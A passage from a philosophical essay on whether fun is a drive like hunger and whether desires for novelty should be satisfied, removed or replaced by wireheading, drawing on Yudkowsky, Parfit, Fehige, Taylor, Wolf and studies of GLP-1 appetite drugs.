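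Saccharin has no calories, so it can't make up an energy deficit, but animals seek it because it tastes sweet. What makes an animal work for food or water is therefore partly separate from what makes it stop, and a substitute may provide one without the other.

The discovery pill is rather like saccharin, since it gives the mathematician the usual sign of having learned something without the learning. Copying the library into her brain is more like the stomach tube, since it would fill every gap in her knowledge without giving her the part she enjoys.

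Curiosity may be easier to fool than hunger in one respect. The wooden block quieted the hunger neurons only briefly, and an animal that ate nothing but saccharin would keep losing energy until its body responded. Someone who hears a false but convincing explanation of a magic trick may be satisfied for the rest of her life, because believing it causes no physical shortage that would alert her to the mistake. She will find out only if she tries the trick or someone who knows better tells her.

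| | Hunger | Rough play in young rats | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A shortage of energy, or tempting food | Time without play, and a partner | Uncertainty, often after a cue |
| Is it unpleasant? | Often, but perhaps not when food is near | Unclear | Sometimes, though people seek it out |
| What ends it | Food, until the deficit returns | Play, for a while | An answer |
| Does a substitute end it? | Only briefly, unless it nourishes | Company without wrestling does not | A false answer can, if she believes it |

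Young rats' desire for rough play comes closest to hunger, because it grows when they go without play and fades after they have played. Curiosity is less like hunger because, although it can be satisfied, it usually starts with something a person comes across rather than something she has run out of. The desire for a long game or a hard proof is even less like hunger, because people choose the difficulty and often hope it will last.

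So premise 4, that people want fun as the hungry want food, is at best true of some fun. A person who goes without food will become hungry even if she has never heard of bread. But the mathematician began to want her proof when she read the theorem, and if she had never read it, she wouldn't miss the proof.

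## If fun is an evolved drive, why not satisfy it directly or remove it?

If the mathematician would never have missed her proof without reading the theorem, it is fair to ask why she should go on wanting such things. The case against keeping the taste for novelty and play goes like this:

1. People desire fun because that desire led their ancestors to explore and practise.
2. In a solved world, exploring and practising are no longer useful.
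3. So the only good thing left about fun is its pleasure.
4. So people should get that pleasure in the easiest way, or else remove the desire.

This is a debunking argument, which means that it tries to discredit a value by explaining where the value came from.

Yudkowsky accepts premise 1 in *In Praise of Boredom*, but his view gives a reason to reject step 3. He points out that sex is fun even for people who use birth control. Contraception defeats the purpose for which sex evolved, but most couples were never having sex for that purpose, so they still have their own reasons for it. Similarly, the usefulness of exploring explains why people like novelty, but it need not be why they seek it. If exploring stops being useful, they still have a reason to seek novelty, because they value it for its own sake.

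He contrasts people with a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine also has to explore, because it may find better ways of making paperclips. Suppose it has 1,000 days and can make 100 paperclips a day. It can spend any day on research instead, which produces no paperclips that day but raises its daily output by 1 from then on. If it spends the first $k$ days on research, its total is

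$$(1000 - k)(100 + k).$$

The total is highest at $k = 450$, when the machine makes 302,500 paperclips, compared with 100,000 if it does no research. After day 450 it does the same thing every day for 550 days. It doesn't get bored, because it sought novelty only to make more paperclips. If it had known the best method from the start, it would not have explored at all.

A person in a solved world is like a machine that already has the best method, except that the person still gets bored. Yudkowsky thinks the two differ in their values and that neither is mistaken. He imagines aliens without human boredom who spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they found. The aliens might leave the search for a better game to machines that aren't conscious.

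Yudkowsky's answer defends people who want novelty, but it isn't an objection to the aliens. If people value novelty only because evolution happened to produce minds like theirs, someone who doesn't value it isn't making a mistake, and Yudkowsky can't tell her that she is missing something by her own standards.

### People who enjoy repetition

In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether Yudkowsky has described human boredom or only his own. He says quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. He thinks that when such people want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

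Another reader distinguishes people who can enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times from people who must have the latest game in *Final Fantasy*, a series of long adventure games. The reader points out that plenty of people like bowling, even though it is simpler than handball, and proposes dividing the available energy equally between the two groups. People who are content with simple games would enjoy themselves for longer than those who need ever more complexity, who would use up their half quickly.

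One reply to Hanson is that the lives he describes vary more than they seem to, and that the people living them could not bear to repeat a year as exactly as a video game repeats a level. This is probably true of careers, but it is less convincing for bowling, where the variation is small and hardly anyone seems to mind.

Yudkowsky allows some repetition. He doesn't want people to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when they see new evidence, although they do both all their lives. He wants novelty at the levels between these. He imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it learns to watch its own code and sees the same few subroutines running in every position. The example also suggests a problem for him, because whether an activity is repetitive depends on how closely one looks. He could think all of a bowler's games were alike when she thinks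 no two were.

Interest can also come back by itself. One reader gives the example of eating strawberries every six months. They may never again be as good as the first time, but they don't obviously keep getting worse. Someone with enough pleasures like this could rotate through them for a lifetime without learning anything.

These objections count against treating fun as learning, but they do little to help the case for the button. A woman who has bowled every Thursday for thirty years evidently doesn't need novelty, but she may still want to bowl rather than just feel as though she had.

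### Pleasure evolved too

The debunking argument, like Crisp's evolutionary explanation of why achievement seems good, applies to pleasure too. In a solved world, machines can feed everyone, keep them warm, and produce children if anyone wants them, so pleasure is no longer useful either. If people have no reason to satisfy a desire once it loses its evolutionary use, they have no more reason to seek the reward from the button than to seek the proof.

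The participant in *Natural wireheadings* who defended Button A partly anticipates this. He keeps pleasure, the mechanism evolution gave him for pursuing goals, and ignores the further goal of reproducing. He considers boredom a defect. He says he has watched more than 90% of the anime that could interest him and now rarely enjoys any, so he would much rather have one perfect entertainment that stayed perfect. When he found his favourite song, he played it about 4,000 times in a row.

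But he also admits he can't explain why pleasure is good and pain isn't, except that it feels that way to him. He finds it arbitrary whether to care only about experience or about other things as well, so he picks the simpler option. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one explanation of the facts to another, but a much weaker reason to stop caring about something. If it were a strong one, he could simplify further by not caring about pleasure.

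A hedonist's better reply is that we know pleasure and pain directly. The belief that achievement is good might be a useful illusion, but nobody needs a belief about toothache to find it bad. Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that this reply fails too, because selection has influenced all our evaluative attitudes, including our attitude to pain. That casts doubt on any claim that pain is bad independently of what creatures care about. Street concludes that things still matter, but that their value depends on the attitudes of those who value them, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's position.

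Even if the hedonist is right that feeling pleasure shows that it is good, the debunking argument also depends on the claim that nothing else is good, which the feeling can't establish.

### Is it a gain to create a desire and then fulfil it?

People in a solved world might be able to choose their desires. They would then want to know whether having and fulfilling a desire for fun is any better than not having the desire. Philosophers have long asked the same question about hunger.

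In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian, claims that the best life is one of large appetites and the means to satisfy them. Socrates answers with a picture of people in Hades who carry water in a colander to a leaky vessel. The colander stands for the soul of the ignorant. He also compares two men with jars of wine, honey and milk. One man's jars are sound, so he can rest once he has filled them, while the other's leak and he must refill them day and night or suffer. Callicles replies that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone. Socrates asks whether someone with an itch, free to scratch it all his life, would be living happily.

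Both of them have a point. Endless scratching is unappealing, but so is sitting beside a row of full jars. The picture fits hunger better than it fits the desire for a proof, which doesn't begin with a loss. Plato makes a similar distinction in a later dialogue, the *Philebus*, where he allows that some pleasures, such as those of certain smells and of learning, don't depend on a painful lack.

In the forum thread, the person who asked for examples of natural wireheading listed scratching an itch, along with resting when tired and the relief of having emptied one's bowels. Another participant asks whether anyone really values scratching in itself, and imagines a mechanical body that never itches but whose "splines" occasionally need "reticulating", which feels even better than scratching. Would someone with that body be sorry to lose the itch? The first person answers that someone who gives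 up particular activities so easily has no reason to stop before trading all of them for one enormous pleasure. A third participant would trade scratching for a different pleasure that was both more intense and more complex, but not for a stronger version of eating a potato chip.

Scratching is a poor candidate for something to value for its own sake, because people scratch to make an itch stop. Most people would use a cream that prevented the itch, but a climber would not want the mountain removed. Resting when tired is perhaps in between, since people enjoy it partly because they liked what made them tired.

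In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) isolates desire from pleasure and pain. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have enough of the drug, and the injection hardly feels like anything.

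Some desire theories are *summative*: they add up the strengths of all the fulfilled desires and subtract those of the unfulfilled ones. Suppose each morning's craving has strength 10 and your lasting wish not to be an addict has strength 500. After fifty mornings the fulfilled cravings balance the unfulfilled wish, and after a year you are ahead by $3650 - 500 = 3150$. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has made your life much better by making you an addict. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

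Parfit shows that we can't exclude the cravings just because you would rather not have them. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and would also rather not have that desire. If unwelcome desires didn't count, the theory would imply that her pain can't be bad for her. Parfit prefers *global* theories, which consider only a person's preferences about her life as a whole or some substantial part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so on a global theory the injections make your life worse.

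On a global theory, the answer about hunger differs from person to person. A keen cook may want a life with a good appetite, while someone who finds meals a nuisance may not. The mathematician probably wants to spend her life on one project after another, so acquiring a new desire to prove something is a gain for her if she can fulfil it.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that desires that are too easy to satisfy pose a related problem for desire theories in general. For example, a woman might train herself to want each of a million grains of sand to stay where it is. If fulfilled desires are good simply because they are fulfilled, her million fulfilled desires ought to make her very well off.

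The German philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids all such results by denying that a new, fulfilled desire adds anything. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Fehige holds that this does her no good. On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, it matters only that people don't have unfulfilled preferences, so having a preference and fulfilling it is exactly as good as never having had it.

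The three views can be compared on the same desires, leaving aside any pleasure they bring:

| New desire | Summative theory | Global theory | Fehige |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving for the drug, fulfilled every morning | A gain | A loss, if she would rather not be an addict | No gain, and she has an unfulfilled wish to be free of it |
| Hunger, always followed by dinner | A gain | Depends on whether she wants a life with appetite in it | No gain |
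| A wish to prove a theorem, fulfilled | A gain | A gain, if she wants a life with such projects | No gain in itself |
| A wish to prove a theorem, never fulfilled | A loss | Depends on whether she values trying | A loss |

Even on Fehige's view, the mathematician may be better off for acquiring a new desire. The view seems to count against fun because, at best, she ends her year no better off than if she had wanted nothing. But she already has desires before she opens the library, and one of them may be to have something to work on, since bored people often want something to want. If so, acquiring a new desire fulfils an old one, which leaves her better off than if she had stayed bored.

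The view that fulfilled preferences add nothing is open to doubt, because it implies that an empty world is better than a world full of delighted people in which one person has one small unfulfilled wish. Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lists several philosophers who have criticised Fehige and calls Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug the most interesting. Someone who thinks pleasure is good in itself can also agree that Kate gains nothing from wanting the tree to be red, but add that she would gain something if the sight of it delighted her.

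### Sisyphus and the table legs

The pill that Fehige gives Kate makes her want what is going to happen anyway. The philosopher Richard Taylor had earlier described a similar case in *Good and Evil* (1970). In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor supposes that the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that gives him a powerful desire to roll stones, so he spends eternity doing what he most wants to do.

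Taylor also considers leaving Sisyphus's desires alone and letting his stones stay at the top, where he builds them into a beautiful temple that will last forever. But Taylor thinks that once the temple is finished, Sisyphus would have nothing more to do and would be infinitely bored. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from a person's own will to do what he is doing, not from what he produces. If that is right, people in a solved world have lost much less than they might fear.

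Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), accepts that the contented Sisyphus is better off than the miserable one, but doubts that his life has become meaningful. Either the substance deludes him into seeing something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so much that he no longer notices how little there is to see. For Wolf, a meaningful life requires loving things that are worth loving and engaging with them in a positive way.

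Wolf's two possibilities may not be the only ones. Sisyphus might see that rolling the stone achieves nothing and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy bowling. Wolf could still say that stone-rolling isn't worth an eternity of anyone's love, and most readers would agree. But this relies on a judgment about which activities are worthwhile, and she doesn't claim to have a complete theory of that.

The table-leg carver Yudkowsky discusses is Peer, an uploaded mind in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer chose the program, his "exoself", that gives him a new passion at random intervals. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty*, Peer has spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, written over three hundred comic operas, and proved new results in group theory that no other mathematician will ever see. Now he carves table legs. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than carving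 his 200,000th leg, although he knows that his exoself will probably interest him in something else before then.

Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, but several readers are less upset. One points out that nobody is forcing Peer to carve. Another imagines that on the 89,402nd leg Peer finds something crawling in the wood and has to revise his whole theory of table legs. A third doesn't think Peer has run out of better things to do. In this reader's interpretation, the exoself picks tasks of every kind at random, and table legs happened to come after a run of difficult ones.

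That interpretation makes Peer's life look better, because it includes opera, science and mathematics as well as carpentry. It also makes his present contentment a little stranger, since he prefers table legs to group theory only because a random process selected them.

Neither Sisyphus nor Peer is a wirehead in the sense used here, because their pleasure still comes from an activity, even though someone has tampered with their desires. If a thief took the stone, Sisyphus would be distraught. If Peer's counter showed 200,000 when he had carved only 150,000, he would have failed to do what he wanted, even if he never checked. A wirehead needs only the current and wouldn't care about losing anything else.

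Still, all three have matched their minds to their circumstances so that disappointment is unlikely. Taylor's Sisyphus can hardly fail, because the stone will always be there and will always roll down. In this respect he is more like Kate than like a climber who may never reach the summit. If the mathematician could set her own desires, she could choose to want only the proofs she was certain to find, but she would then have very little left to try for.

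She would also need some way of deciding what to want. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in an especially useful branch of applied mathematics but prefers to count the blades of grass in various lawns. If fulfilling his informed preferences is what makes his life go best, it may be better for him to count grass. Parfit doubts that we can accept this. In a solved world, the man's choice would look less foolish because he would no longer be giving up anything useful. An objective-list theorist could still object that mathematics is more worth doing than counting grass, but someone who holds that only the man's preferences matter could not.

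*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that makes a happy person abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but gives her a life with more well-being, whether measured by how it feels to her or by how many of her desires she fulfils. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has now. This seems right about her husband and children, but less clearly right about an interest in table legs, or perhaps in theorems, because people change their interests all the time without feeling that they have betrayed anything.

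### Could small improvements lead step by step to bliss?

Some defenders of bliss argue that people refuse complete bliss only because it is so far from their present state. Nearly everyone would accept a small improvement in mood, and then they would welcome another. Eventually they would be just short of complete bliss, and the last step would seem obvious. These defenders conclude that the original refusal was only a prejudice about the word "wireheading".

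The trouble is that the steps may also change what she cares about. Suppose she rates her life by adding her pleasure $P$ to the value of her engagement with the world $E$, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$V = P + wE$$

At the start $w = 1$. The first improvement raises $P$ by 2 and lowers $E$ by 1, so she accepts it and gains 1. It also makes her care less about engagement, so $w$ falls to 0.25. The second improvement raises $P$ by 2 but lowers $E$ by 5. By her new standard this is a gain of $2 - 1.25 = 0.75$, so she accepts it too. By her original standard, the two steps together leave her worse off by $6 - 4 = 2$.

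She made no mistake at either step, given what she cared about at the time. But if she had foreseen both steps, she would have refused the first one, or found a way to stop after it.

A defender of bliss can reply that a person's original standard has no special authority. A depressed patient may also think before treatment that getting better would be pointless, and few people would leave her depressed for that reason. The comparison is reasonable, but it relies on the fact that most people, including most recovered patients, agree that depression distorts judgment. The two sides here disagree about whether a love of mathematics does too.

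Besides, if each step can change her preferences so that she welcomes the next, the same method could lead her anywhere. An engineer could gradually lead her to an interest in table legs, or bring a wirehead back to mathematics by making him slightly more curious each week. So even if someone would agree to every step, that is poor evidence that the result is good.

Parfit's own theory has a version of this problem. He imagines an evening when he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will be glad of whichever he chooses. He suggests that the better evening is the one he would be more strongly glad to have chosen. If the mathematician would be mildly glad of her year of proofs and a wirehead would be ecstatically glad of the button, this test appears to favour the button. By the same test, a device that made people approve more strongly of whatever they had just done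 would improve any choice. That is a good reason not to apply the test when one of the options would change the person doing the judging.

### Removing the desire

Someone persuaded by the debunking argument may prefer to remove the desire for fun rather than satisfy it. Without it, she wouldn't be bored in a solved world and wouldn't need the library or the button.

Harry Frankfurt's *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) gives a reason for caution. A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake. According to Frankfurt, someone with no final ends would have no purposes to act on, and a life without purposeful activity is boring. On his account, a bored person's attention weakens and she notices fewer differences between things. If this went far enough, it would amount to the end of conscious experience. So he regards the aversion to boredom as something like an urge to keep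 one's mind alive.

Frankfurt also argues that if having worthwhile things to do is itself important, then an end is valuable partly because it gives people something to do. This reverses the usual relation, in which people value an activity for its end. The premise that exploring is no longer useful in a solved world therefore overlooks that wanting to find things out gives people a reason to do things.

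An engineer could offer to remove both the desire for fun and the unpleasantness of boredom. That would deal with the suffering but not with the fading attention, which is what Frankfurt's argument is mostly about. Someone who doesn't object to a quiet, undifferentiated mind can still accept the offer. Callicles would have said that she was choosing to live like a stone, but if she is content, she may have nothing to complain about.

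His argument is strongest against removing every end at once. If the mathematician lost her desire for novelty, she would still have her friends and her garden, provided she valued them for their own sake. If she lost only her appetite, she would still have mathematics as well.

Doctors can already weaken the appetite for food. The drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that makes people feel full, and tirzepatide also imitates a second hormone. In a trial of 114 adults, Martin and colleagues (2025) compared tirzepatide with a placebo and with an older drug of the same kind. After three weeks, people on tirzepatide had cut their intake at an unrestricted lunch by about 525 kilocalories more than people on the placebo. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and reacted less to food around them.

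In a survey of 550 semaglutide users, presented in 2025 by the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, 62% recalled constant thoughts about food before treatment, and 16% said they had them now. The company has an interest in the result, and people may misremember how they used to feel. But the difference is large, and many users are evidently relieved to lose these thoughts.

These figures don't measure how much people enjoyed the food they ate. Some users say food has become dull and they no longer look forward to dinner, while others say they enjoy small meals as much as ever. Either is possible, since a drug could reduce wanting without reducing liking.

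It may also be hard to weaken only one desire. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank. They were presumably better off, but someone who wanted to lose only her interest in snacks might not want to lose her interest in wine too.

People who take these drugs usually want to lose weight or protect their health, so they give up some appetite for the sake of something they care about more. On Parfit's global theory, this trade can easily make their lives go better. In a solved world, nobody would need the drugs for health, and people would have to decide whether they wanted hunger for its own sake. Quite a few might choose to have none, or just enough to enjoy dinner.

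They could also try it for a while, because appetite generally returns when people stop taking the drug. The mathematician could likewise spend a year without her desire for novelty. But if the treatment worked, she would not be bored at the end of the year and might see no reason to stop, so she would have to arrange beforehand for somebody else to end it.
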